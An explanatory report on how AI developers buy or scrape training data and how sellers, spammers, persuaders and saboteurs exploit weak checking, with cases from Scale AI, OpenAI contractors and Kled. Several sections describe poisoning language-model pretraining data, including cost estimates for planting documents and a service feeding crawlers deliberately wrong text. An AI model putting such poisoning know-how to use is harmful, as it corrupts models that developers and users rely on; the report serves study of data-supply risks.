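# How sellers, spammers and propagandists exploit AI developers that buy or scrape training data without checking it

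## How do AI developers get their data, and how much do they check it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from training data, which is mostly text, plus images and recordings for models that handle them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until it can predict the next fragment of text across a collection of trillions of words. In fine-tuning, the model then learns from a smaller set of examples chosen to shape how it behaves. Developers can't commission enough writing for pretraining, so they gather text that other people produced for other reasons.

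Because of that dependence, anyone who controls a web page that a developer copies, or an archive that a developer buys, controls a small part of what the model learns from. Some of these people want to be paid for worthless material, and others want a chatbot to recommend a product or repeat a political claim. Their chances of success depend a good deal on how closely the developer checks the data.

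Developers disclose little about their sources. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a mix of public web data, commercially acquired datasets and data it generates itself, according to a spokesperson quoted by Sataua (2026) in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’*. Outsiders can supply data through the first two, which work quite differently.

### One web page, from crawl to model

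Large AI developers collect web pages with their own crawlers, which are programs that visit pages automatically and store copies of them. A crawler might find an amateur's page on adjusting bicycle gears, for example, by following a link from a cycling forum. The page's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by putting a small file on the site, but nothing forces them to comply. Many large developers also use Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation releases in regular batches, typically of two billion pages or more. Common Crawl does not check whether the information on those pages is correct.

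The stored copy mixes the page's main text with menus, cookie notices, advertising and code. An extraction program removes most of this extra material and keeps what looks like the main text. It makes mistakes, and may drop the table of gear ratios but keep an advert.

The page then goes through several filters. A language detector labels it as English, and simple rules discard pages that are very short, repeat the same line or consist mostly of links. Many developers add a classifier, a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developer already likes, such as encyclopaedia articles. They drop every page that scores below a chosen cutoff, called the curation threshold. These filters test a page's language, form and style, not its accuracy, so a clearly written page with wrong advice about the gears will score about as well as one with right advice.

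Suppose ten other sites have copied the bicycle page. Software for removing duplicates finds exact copies by comparing short digital fingerprints, and near copies by measuring how many sequences of words two pages share. It keeps one version and deletes the rest. But if someone has thoroughly reworded each copy, all of them may stay in the data.

These steps, together with any manual selection, are called curation, and they remove most of what the crawler collected. When OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, it reported cutting 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, a little over one per cent of the original size.

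If the developer keeps the bicycle page, it mixes the page with books, code and other sources and trains the model on all of them. Whatever the page contributed is then spread across the model's internal numbers, not stored as a file, and deleting the page from the web does not remove that contribution from the model.

### Training and retrieval

The same page can reach a chatbot's users by a second route, called retrieval. When someone asks about bicycle gears, many chatbots search the web, fetch a handful of pages and give the model the text of those pages along with the question. The model uses the pages for that one answer and learns nothing lasting from them.

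Planted text has different effects through the two routes. If the page's owner adds a false claim that one brand of gear cable never stretches, a chatbot that uses retrieval may repeat it as soon as a search engine has listed the new version, perhaps within hours. The chatbot will usually show a link, so a careful user can see where the claim came from. The claim affects only answers to questions for which the page ranks well, and the effect ends when the owner or the search engine removes the page.

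The false line can enter a model through training only after a crawler collects it, it passes every filter and the developer trains the next model, which can take many months. That model also learns from other text about gear cables, which can outweigh the false line. But if the model does learn it, the line can appear in answers to many kinds of questions, with no link to show where it came from, until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

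If a chatbot repeats a false claim the day after someone publishes it, that is evidence about the chatbot's search results, not its training data.

### From a company's Slack to a laboratory

Web pages usually show finished work but not how people produced it. This has become a problem for developers who want to build agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, gives an example of the data these developers want. A support ticket records that an employee cannot log in to a website. Engineers argue about the cause on Slack (a workplace chat service), an email contains the final fix, and the code archive shows the change they made. Together, the four records show an agent in training how the problem was solved from start to finish, and almost none of this material would ever appear on a public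 page.

Companies that are closing down have years of such records and no further use for them. When Shanna Johnson closed cielo24, a transcription and captioning company, she hired SimpleClosure, a firm that handles the paperwork for shutting down startups. She also sold 13 years of the company's Slack messages, emails and task records, according to the Forbes report quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*.

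SimpleClosure acts as the broker in such sales. Its platform, Asset Hub, offers the archive to buyers and is meant to anonymise it before the sale, though Futurism's *Whale Fall* qualifies that claim with "supposedly". The buyer is often another intermediary. Surge AI, for instance, buys data to build reinforcement learning gyms, which Gizmodo describes as simulated environments. In them, an agent practises office tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. An AI laboratory that trains its model in such a gym may be two sales away from the people who wrote the messages, and it depends on the firms in between for any assurance about what the archive contains.

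### What the archives cost

The trade is young and growing fast. Around the time Asset Hub opened in April 2026, SimpleClosure's chief executive, Dori Yona, counted nearly 100 deals over the previous year and a little over $1 million recovered for founders, or roughly $10,000 a deal, according to Futurism. By October, Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals, and SimpleClosure expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Protege, which helps businesses work out whether their internal data is fit to sell, had handled at least $100 million of data transactions by August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to 财联社.

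Prices for a single archive vary enormously, and some reported figures are amounts people mentioned rather than amounts paid. In one actual sale, Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto startup in 2026, netted about $25,000 for its code and was waiting for perhaps $15,000 more for its workspace data, Newsroom America reports.

Eight days after Max Greenwald's startup, Warmly, announced that HubSpot would acquire it, he received an email from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's Slack messages, code records, documents and meeting transcripts. Other data companies wrote in the following days, and Greenwald turned them all down, according to 财联社.

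The highest prices for ordinary companies' data come from sales pitches. WIRED reviewed emails in which brokers invited companies to sell their internal files for one-off fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, and one broker suggested that $2 million was possible, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). The brokers also described public data as exhausted and put laboratories' spending on private data at more than $45 billion. Brokers earn money when companies agree to sell, so these figures are better evidence of how brokers advertise than of what laboratories pay.

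One large sale is on the public record because it went through a bankruptcy court. Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026, and in August Google outbid Mercor for the airline's internal data with an offer of $10 million. Early reports counted 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) reports that a court filing in November raised those figures to about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, and also listed 91 million stored files and about 30 million lines of code. Google paid about 1.7 cents per message by the first count and about 0.4 cents per email or Teams item by the second. The published number of emails rose nineteenfold after the auction without changing the price, so the number of emails probably didn't determine the price, although Google may have known the true volume all along.

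The sale also shows that checks for privacy attract more attention than checks for quality. The flight attendants' union objected that the data was confidential (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). Google then agreed to leave out medical data, drug test results, disciplinary records and identity documents, to remove identifying details, and to let an independent assessor review the result. These conditions all protect employees' privacy. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. It was up to Google to judge whether the messages were good training material, and Google has not said how it did so.

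AI labs and data brokers also approach individuals. SmarterArticles reports that in June 2026 Google invited some Android developers to a confidential pilot that would pay them for the code of their apps and abandoned projects, at a rate nobody outside the pilot knows. In Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*, a journalist recounts being contacted by a "data procurement worker". A marketplace called Verb lets people sell their personal data at a price they set, guided by the company's estimate, according to Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026).

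New laws may reduce the supply of workplace records. Legislators in Washington state are promoting a bill that would ban employers from selling these records, even with names removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*).

### Old books

Some developers buy printed books and scan them. According to Sataua, court records that became public in 2025 showed that Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the remains away. Amazon does the same. In July 2026, a bookseller received an order for around 1,000 books through the online marketplace Biblio and agreed to hide a tracking device in one of them, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2026). 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* reports that the device ended up at an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees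 said they only receive books, cut them up and scan them.

A common explanation for why AI companies buy old books is that the books contain no AI-written text. Chatbots produce a growing share of the web, and a developer that wants only human writing cannot easily filter out their text page by page, a step that is unnecessary for books printed before chatbots existed. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* revealed that ISBNdb, a company that runs a database of book titles, built a sales pitch on this idea. The Next Web's *AI firms are buying up old books* summarizes the pitch as a promise of the only text that machines have not contaminated.

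The pitch is weak evidence of what buyers want, because it came from a firm that was trying to attract customers and, by its own account, had none. 404 Media reported that ISBNdb took the page down after the coverage, called it "a test of market interest" and said it had never bought, scanned or sold a book. Books also have other advantages for developers. Most of them were edited, and a federal judge has ruled that training on lawfully purchased copies is fair use.

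One other order does fit the theory. A company called 2077AI sent Dutch antiquarian booksellers a list of 3,001 titles, mostly academic books published in 2020 and 2021, just before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But 2077AI did not answer Sataua's questions about what the books were for.

### Degrees of checking

The least selective buyers and crawlers take whatever exists. Booksellers suspect that AI companies are buying their way through the whole list of ISBNs, the serial numbers that publishers give to books, because the big orders never include rare books too old to have one. FlowingData quotes this theory from 404 Media's investigation, which also reports that Amazon's workers scan each book's barcode before its pages. If the booksellers are right, the buyers aren't checking whether each book is worth having.

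Developers check most web text with software because there is too much for people to read. At one minute a page, reading a single Common Crawl batch of two billion pages would take about 17,000 people a full working year. Automatic filters are cheap and catch a lot of junk, but their criteria are fixed, so an adversary can write text to meet them.

Stricter developers choose publishers, websites or sellers they trust, then take the contents without reading them all. This works as long as the source stays as trustworthy as it was when they chose it. The strictest practice is to have people inspect every item. Developers can afford this mainly for the small collections they use in fine-tuning, where the risk is instead that the paid workers cut corners.

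No large developer checks all its data equally carefully. The same laboratory may filter web pages by machine, buy books in bulk and pay specialists to check a few thousand fine-tuning examples by hand. It can also be strict about one property of the data and lax about another. For example, the terms of the Spirit sale cover privacy in detail but do not address quality. The word "indiscriminate" is therefore best applied to how a developer checks a particular batch of data for a particular flaw.

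### Can buyers tell what an archive is worth?

A straightforward way to measure a dataset's value is to train two otherwise identical copies of a model, one with the dataset and one without, and compare their results on the same tasks. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that no company has released a test comparing training on workplace archives with the alternatives, and that pricing remains uncertain. Serious alternatives include paying people to invent realistic office tasks and having a model generate them.

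Labs may well run such tests in private, since a company that knew which archives worked would have no reason to tell its competitors. But a lab needs the data before it can run the test. For a gym, someone also has to turn the archive into tasks, so a poor result might reflect the gym builder's work rather than the archive. The first buyer of a particular company's Slack history has to name a price before any of this happens.

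Buyers can't easily judge the quality of a company's archive from outside. Nick Heiner, who leads the gym work at Surge AI, says that one company's Slack history can be worth more than another's Slack, emails and calendars combined, if its conversations have variety and depth. Futurism also questions whether AI can learn much about business from a failed company. This matters less for narrow tasks, because a startup can fail for lack of customers even though its engineers fix login problems well, but a buyer would have to read the threads to know. The wide range of prices is consistent with buyers struggling to judge quality, though it could also reflect real differences between the archives.

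Size is much easier to see than quality. A buyer can count the messages, the years they cover and the services they come from. Axios notes that people who share more on Verb's marketplace can charge more. This gives sellers a strong incentive to add material and little reason to care whether it is any good.

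## Who gains when a buyer does not check?

Someone selling an archive has a reason to pad it. But many of the people who feed bad material to AI developers get no money from them, and their other motives affect both the text they produce and what would make them stop.

Four groups gain when a buyer does not check. Sellers want payment for the data and do not care what a model learns from it. Promoters want a chatbot to mention a product. Persuaders want a chatbot to spread a belief, perhaps about a war or a vaccine. Saboteurs want the model to get worse. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) separates adversaries who treat a future model as a way to reach its users, which covers promoters and persuaders, from those who target the model itself.

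A seller's text only has to look good until the buyer pays. Promoters and persuaders need the model to be good, because few people take advice from a chatbot that talks nonsense, so their text will tend to be fluent and mostly true.

The most visible saboteurs are people who object to AI companies scraping their work. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that described some action against AI, such as blocking crawlers or running essays through AI detectors. Only 151 of these, or 4.6 per cent, concerned data poisoning. That count mostly excludes Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures to corrupt image generators, because the researchers classed it with tools that protect artists' images. Including every mention of Nightshade would raise the share to nearly a fifth at most. Most of the posts about these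 protective tools only discuss them.

Saboteurs may be few, but some of them can easily get bad data into scraped datasets. A service called Poison Fountain gives visiting crawlers text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. Its users don't have to guess which pages a crawler will collect, and some of the output has already reached Common Crawl.

### The seller's profit

For a seller who is paid by the item, the sum is short:

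*profit per item = acceptance rate × price − cost of production*

Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer pays $1 for each written answer to a question, and a seller can have a language model fake one for $0.02. The seller profits unless the buyer catches at least 98 per cent of the fakes. If a check catches 95 per cent, the 5 per cent that get through bring in an average of 5 cents per fake submitted, which leaves the seller a profit of 3 cents.

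An honest seller who spends $0.80 on each answer makes $0.20 on each if the buyer accepts all of them. That is more than the faker makes per answer, but a person can write only so many answers in a day. The faker earns more in total by submitting seven fakes for every honest answer. If the faker submits twenty, a check that catches 95 per cent of fakes lets one through, and half of the answers the buyer pays for are worthless.

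A buyer who rejects too many answers hurts honest sellers far more than fakers, who can stay in business even if 97 per cent of their answers are rejected. An honest seller who spends $0.80 on each answer needs the buyer to accept four in five, so a check that wrongly rejects a quarter of good work drives honest sellers out.

This arithmetic assumes that the buyer pays by the item and that a rejected fake costs the seller only the two cents, which penalties and audits would change. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) documents deals from 2020 to 2025 and identifies five pricing mechanisms, ranging from per-unit licensing to commissioning, so the formula fits only part of the market.

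Paid online surveys are a good test of the formula, because they also pay strangers a small sum for each completed item. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran a survey on seven platforms and included tests designed to expose AI agents. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five most effective tests ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent in a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4 per cent among people who took the survey in person.

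The researchers also asked independent experts to build agents that could pass the tests. One expert, who knew all the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that always passed. But it cost $6.23 per survey to run, and a completed survey paid $1, so its owner would have lost $5.23 each time. Commercial agents with simple instructions failed every time, so they would earn nothing from a buyer who ran these tests and refused to pay for failures.

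Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, an older kind of check that researchers use to spot careless respondents. He warns that cheap AI could turn survey fraud from a labour-intensive, low-margin business into a scalable black market. *AI-powered fraud and the erosion of online survey integrity* reports that the share of usable responses to online surveys fell from 75 to 10 per cent in recent years, and attributes the fall to fraudsters drawn by the payments.

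### What it costs to plant a document

Persuaders have no sale to make. They publish text where crawlers may find it, and most of it never gets into any training set. Their formula is:

*cost per document in the training set = cost per attempt ÷ inclusion probability*

Suppose a program posts comments on web pages at a tenth of a cent each, and one comment in a thousand ends up in the training data. Each comment that gets in then costs $1, so a persuader who wants 250 of them needs 250,000 attempts and $250. The one-in-a-thousand rate is realistic, because Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment's chance of being included is slightly higher.

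The persuader weighs that cost against votes, public opinion or some other benefit that the developer doesn't provide and so can't reduce. A developer who stops buying from brokers puts dishonest sellers out of business but doesn't affect persuaders. The developer can only make persuaders' attempts more expensive or less likely to succeed. If a stricter filter cuts the inclusion probability to a tenth, the 250 documents cost $2,500, which a government could easily afford.

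The cost might matter more to a promoter, who pays the same amount but gains only the limited profit from extra sales. Someone who makes a few dollars' profit on each gear cable would need several hundred more customers to recover $2,500. But many promoters already publish the same text for human readers, so any effect on a chatbot costs them nothing extra.

The persuader also has less information than the seller, who finds out which fakes the buyer accepted and can copy them. A persuader usually can't see the training set, and may wait many months for a new model before learning whether the effort had any effect. However, some filters are public, and a persuader can run text through them before publishing it.

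### How bad data drives out good

Fakes hurt honest sellers as well as buyers. Akerlof (1970) explained the mechanism in *The Market for "Lemons"*, with the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). In its background paper on that year's economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article "probably the single most important contribution" in its field.

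In Akerlof's model, owners know how good their cars are and buyers know only the average. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000.

1. At a price of $2,000, every owner would sell. The average car would be worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so no buyer pays $2,000.
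2. At $1,500, the owners of the best cars keep them. The average car still on offer is worth $750 to its owner and $1,125 to a buyer, so no buyer pays $1,500.
3. At $1,125, more of the better cars leave, and the average car on offer is worth about $844 to a buyer.

The price keeps falling until nobody trades, because at any price the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer. Yet a buyer who could see the quality of a particular car would gladly pay its owner's price.

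The same thing can happen to the honest seller of written answers. Suppose a good answer costs the seller $0.80 to produce and is worth $1 to the buyer, while a fake is worth nothing. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay only the average value. If one answer in ten is fake, that is $0.90, and the honest seller still makes a 10-cent profit. Once more than one in five is fake, the average falls below $0.80 and the honest seller leaves. Only fakes remain, and the buyer should pay nothing for them. Akerlof points out that the cost of dishonesty therefore includes the lost honest trade as well as what cheated buyers lose.

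Honest sellers stay longer when the buyer values the data more. If a good answer is worth $4 to the buyer, who pays the average value of the answers, the honest seller can stay until four in five are fake. A laboratory with a large budget may therefore keep its honest suppliers while also paying for an enormous amount of junk.

### Where the lemons model fits data badly

Akerlof's result depends on owners of good cars preferring to keep them rather than sell cheaply. A company that is closing has no other use for its Slack archive, and a good archive costs it no more to hand over than a bad one. So low prices shouldn't drive good archives off the market, although they could drive away specialists who have to spend hours writing each fine-tuning example.

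The model also applies less well when sellers expect repeat business. A company that is closing has no future sales to protect, but the broker who sells its data does. Akerlof lists brand names among the institutions that counteract the problem, because disappointed customers can retaliate by buying less in future. He also describes merchants who earn a living by telling good wares from bad and guaranteeing the good ones. Data brokers could do the same, provided laboratories can trace bad data to the broker who sold it.

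Mechanical Turk, where companies pay anonymous workers for small tasks, had no reputation system. Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued that employers there could not tell good workers from bad, so they paid for average effort and the good workers left (cited in Giberson, 2011). Mechanical Turk had the worst result in the 2026 survey test and stopped accepting new customers at the end of July that year. Both facts fit his account, but neither proves that the lack of a reputation system was the cause.

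Kingsley, Gray and Suri, in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, describe a body of research in which higher pay did not get better work from crowdworkers. This fits less well with Akerlof's model, in which a higher price brings better goods onto the market. A buyer who responds to poor data by raising the price may end up paying more for equally poor data.

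Reputation and identity checks also have limits. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs, so an account's good record may not belong to the person using it. Prolific, which did best in the survey test, checks its participants' identity documents. But *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but an identity check can't establish whether the participant, another person or an AI wrote the answer.

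The lemons problem disappears where the buyer can measure quality before paying, for instance by running a piece of code against a set of tests. Where quality is harder to measure, sellers could give away samples. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) models sellers who must decide how many samples to offer before they know how good their data will be for a particular buyer. Under some conditions none of them offers any, because a sample of bad data loses the sale and a sample of good data can shrink it, since a buyer who trusts the data needs less of it. With enough competing sellers, however, every seller gives away the maximum. Samples in the model are random draws from the full dataset, whereas a dishonest seller would pick out the best ones.

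Sellers can also test and label their own goods, but *Credible Persuasion* (2022) shows why buyers may be right to ignore the labels. Suppose a seller announces that a test has graded half her cars as good. Buyers can count the "good" labels but can't see which cars earned them. She profits most by putting those labels on the cars she most wants to get rid of, which leaves the count unchanged. In this model, the seller can't credibly disclose anything that would improve the market.

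### Models with dishonest sellers

A seller of data can hide its quality, as Akerlof's owners do with the goods they sell, but can also make the data up. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) models a market where this can happen. Buyers want to know the average of some quantity, such as the strength of a material. Contributors can take measurements, each at a known cost, or make numbers up for free. A broker collects the data, sells it and passes the revenue to the contributors. Nobody knows the true average in advance, but everybody knows how widely honest measurements scatter around it.

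If the broker pays by quantity, contributors do best by submitting large invented datasets. If it gives all the work to the cheapest contributor, it has nothing to compare the numbers with. The broker needs only two contributors to fix this. It asks the cheapest for all the measurements except one, gets the last from the second cheapest, and pays both according to how closely their averages agree. If one of them reports honestly, the other does best by reporting honestly too.

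The check costs very little. If a measurement costs the cheapest contributor 10 cents and the second cheapest 12, the broker loses 2 cents by splitting the work between them. Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme can do better when contributors behave strategically. They also prove that no useful scheme can make honesty the best choice regardless of what the others do, because if everyone else is inventing numbers, the broker has no genuine data to compare a contributor's with.

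Several of these assumptions fail for text used to train language models. Two honest people can answer the same question in completely different words, so disagreement is weak evidence of cheating. Cheats who use the same chatbot may agree closely, and paying for agreement would reward them. The method suits tasks with one right answer, such as labelling whether a photograph contains a bicycle.

Akerlof and Chen et al. also assume that buyers understand the risk. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi, 2026) simulates buyers who mostly fail to notice when they buy fakes. The market has 200 buyers and 100 sellers, and 30 per cent of the sellers are frauds. Good data is worth 1 unit, fake data does 2 units of damage, and either costs 0.4 units to buy. A buyer therefore gains 0.6 on a good purchase and loses 2.4 on a fake one, and should leave the market if more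 than 20 per cent of purchases are fake.

About 30 per cent of purchases are fraudulent, but buyers discover only three fakes in ten. On average they see fraud in about 9 per cent of their purchases and conclude that the market is safe enough. At any time 74 per cent of buyers are still buying, at an average loss of 0.21 per buyer per round. The market doesn't collapse as Akerlof's does, and the fraudulent sellers keep making money. Noticing every fake after the purchase would not be enough to protect these buyers, because each learns only from personal experience while new sellers and new buyers keep arriving.

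Mano and colleagues then add a certifying body that verifies sellers' identities, shares records of fraud and catches 90 per cent of fakes before the sale. The average result rises to a gain of 0.54, close to the maximum of 0.55 after the fee. Without the identity checks, the gain falls to 0.48 if each excluded fraudster has a one-in-five chance of returning under a new name each round, and to 0.30 if all of them return at once.

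These numbers come from invented settings, and Sugiyama works for the Data Society Alliance, which promotes the certification scheme. The simulation also does not match the scheme, whose certificates would show who supplied a dataset and that nobody had altered it since, but not that its contents were true. A seller with a verified identity could still sell an unaltered file of worthless text.

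## Do people sell fake data to AI companies?

People do sell fake data to AI companies, and buyers have caught some of them. The best-documented cases involve individuals who are paid a small amount for each answer, rating or photograph. None of these cases involves an invented company archive, although archives sell for far more. A convincing archive would be harder to fake because its messages, emails and code must be consistent with each other. A successful fake would also go unreported.

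### Spam at Scale AI

Scale AI hires large numbers of freelancers to write, rate and label material for AI developers. Its Bulba Experts programme was supposed to have specialists in various fields help train Google's models. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a June 2025 report by the magazine Inc. on internal documents from the programme. According to that report, contributors flooded the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, meaning gibberish, incorrect information and "thought processes" that GPT had generated.

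Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid anyway because catching them all became almost impossible. A former manager at Remotasks, one of the platforms Scale uses to recruit, said clients asked for people with particular degrees but nobody verified the degrees. The manager also recalled colleagues assigning 800 spammers to the team at once. Some spammers whom Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

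Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, it called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. It also advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect text written by ChatGPT.

Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the article was full of inaccuracies and that Scale had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything went to customers, according to the passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). The documents are good evidence that Scale received a lot of spam, but weaker evidence that Google did, because Scale could have paid for a fake answer, then caught it and thrown it away. But the former manager said there weren't enough people to track the spammers down, so some of their work may well have got through.

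Casilli's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* cites a TechCrunch report that Meta, which paid $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale, found the company's data subpar. Spam reaching customers could explain this, but so could poor work done honestly.

### Contractors who used AI to train AI

OpenAI uses contractors to read conversations with ChatGPT and rate or criticise its answers. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several were fired for having AI do the work. He obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors, two of whom said that people had been fired for this. One said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Some projects have more than ten thousand contractors, but we can't calculate the share dismissed without a count of dismissals.

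A contractor who admitted using AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor said they took no joy in the job and turned to AI for "a little boost". The spammers at Scale, by contrast, allegedly submitted complete nonsense. In both cases, a buyer who wants human judgement gets a fake, but the contractor's answers are likely to be much harder to spot.

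Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who has worked on models for various AI companies and admitted to either choosing between answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. In the part of the interview that Slashdot quotes, the contractor said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse", but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

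The damage one such rater can do depends on how many people judge each pair of answers. Suppose one rater in twenty always picks the worse answer, and the rest always pick the better one. If a developer asks one rater about each pair, 5 per cent of the results are wrong. If it asks three and uses the majority's choice, fewer than 1 per cent are wrong, but the developer pays three times as much.

### Why is machine-written work hard to spot?

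Some contractors on the OpenAI projects review other contractors' work. Their written instructions forbid them to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because they "are not reliable." Reviewers look instead for a pattern of clues, such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and work finished very quickly. They are not allowed to tell the contractors what made them suspicious, because that would help cheats hide.

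Research supports this distrust of detectors. Many are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, review evidence that these detectors become much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text, or when the text differs in kind from their training examples. Text that a person and an AI wrote together is even harder to classify. The researchers conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell authentic crowdworker answers from AI-assisted ones.

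The clues reviewers look for are not much more reliable. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers who collect written answers through crowdsourcing, and 28 of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers named unusually fast completion as a sign. But in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found that suspected AI users took longer over a survey than other people, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish early.

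Records of how someone produced an answer can reveal more than the answer itself. Xu and Malkin's software recorded a participant pasting text that included "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button in ChatGPT's interface. The participant deleted those words before submitting the answer, so a reader would not have seen them.

The survey platform Prolific offers researchers a check for AI use based on more than 15 behaviours, including pasting and switching between browser tabs. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent and a precision of 98.7 per cent, meaning that almost everyone the check flagged had used AI.

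These are the company's own figures, and the share of flagged answers that are really AI-written depends on how common AI use is. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 answers are AI-written and the check catches every one. It will also wrongly flag 0.6 per cent of the 9,900 human-written answers, or about 59, so more than a third of the answers it flags will be human-written.

Workers can lose their jobs over false accusations. Business Insider found Scale AI project files that anyone with the link could open. Some labelled workers as "cheating" or "mistakenly banned", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

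### Black screens at Kled

Kled pays people to upload photographs, videos and documents, and sells them to AI laboratories. On 4 May 2026, its founder, Avi Patel, announced that the company had removed its app from Nigeria's app store and blocked connections from the country. He put the fraud rate among Nigerian uploads at about 95 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent in Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines. Pluboard's *Data startup Kled exits Nigeria citing widespread fraud and fake IDs* reports that Patel complained of black screens, duplicate photos, pictures from the internet and AI-generated images.

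Patel also described fake Japanese passports and identity cards with Nigerians' photographs edited into them. In his statement, he said there were "thousands" over one weekend, but in a comment quoted in *Data Startup Kled Flees Nigeria After 95% of Uploads Flagged as Fraudulent* (Sakwa, 2026), he said there were "over 500" in 48 hours.

MEXC's *Kled pulled its AI-training app from Nigeria* (2026) points out that the fraud rate came with no methodology, audit or outside check. The article, which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted from another outlet, argues that Kled offered cash for uploads in a country under economic pressure and then acted surprised at the result. It asks why a company with supposedly fast fraud detection had to ban a whole country. It also argues that such large differences between countries partly reflect a platform's design, including its incentives, identity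 checks and how clearly it explains what it wants.

Patel later gave a more exact figure of 94.2 per cent, based on a sample of 10 million Nigerian uploads, but it isn't clear what he counted as fraud. Advocate.ng's *Kled AI suspends Nigerian operations due to fraud allegations* reports that only a tiny fraction of the uploads in the same review met the quality standards for training. An honest user could also fall short of those standards by uploading a blurred photograph, or the same one twice.

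Even if all those uploads were fraudulent, the figure would not mean that 94 per cent of Nigerian users were cheating. Kled had roughly 25,000 active users in the country, according to MEXC's *Amid a sudden Nigerian ban, Kled AI is accused* (2026). If 5 per cent of them, or 1,250 people, had uploaded about 7,500 files each over four months, they could have produced all the bad files in the sample. That is around 60 files a day, which would be easy for someone uploading black screens.

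Many Nigerian users were angry and accused Kled of stereotyping them, while Patel insisted that the decision had nothing to do with race or nationality. Nigerian digital rights researchers also accused the company of breaking data protection law. They allege, among other things, that Kled kept processing files uploaded by users who had failed its identity check.

Kled's account is still useful evidence that people submit worthless files in bulk when a buyer pays for uploads, although Kled says it found the fakes. Patel complained that a startup could not afford to filter them, and he presented the ban as a way to protect the trust of the laboratories that buy from Kled. He had a commercial reason to look strict because those laboratories are his customers.

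### Accounts for sale

Outlier, another platform owned by Scale AI, pays workers according to the usual wages in their country. Someone in Kenya can therefore earn much more by working through a European's account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an undercover investigation into the trade in such accounts. People buy and sell them in Facebook and WhatsApp groups, along with accounts on Prolific and other platforms.

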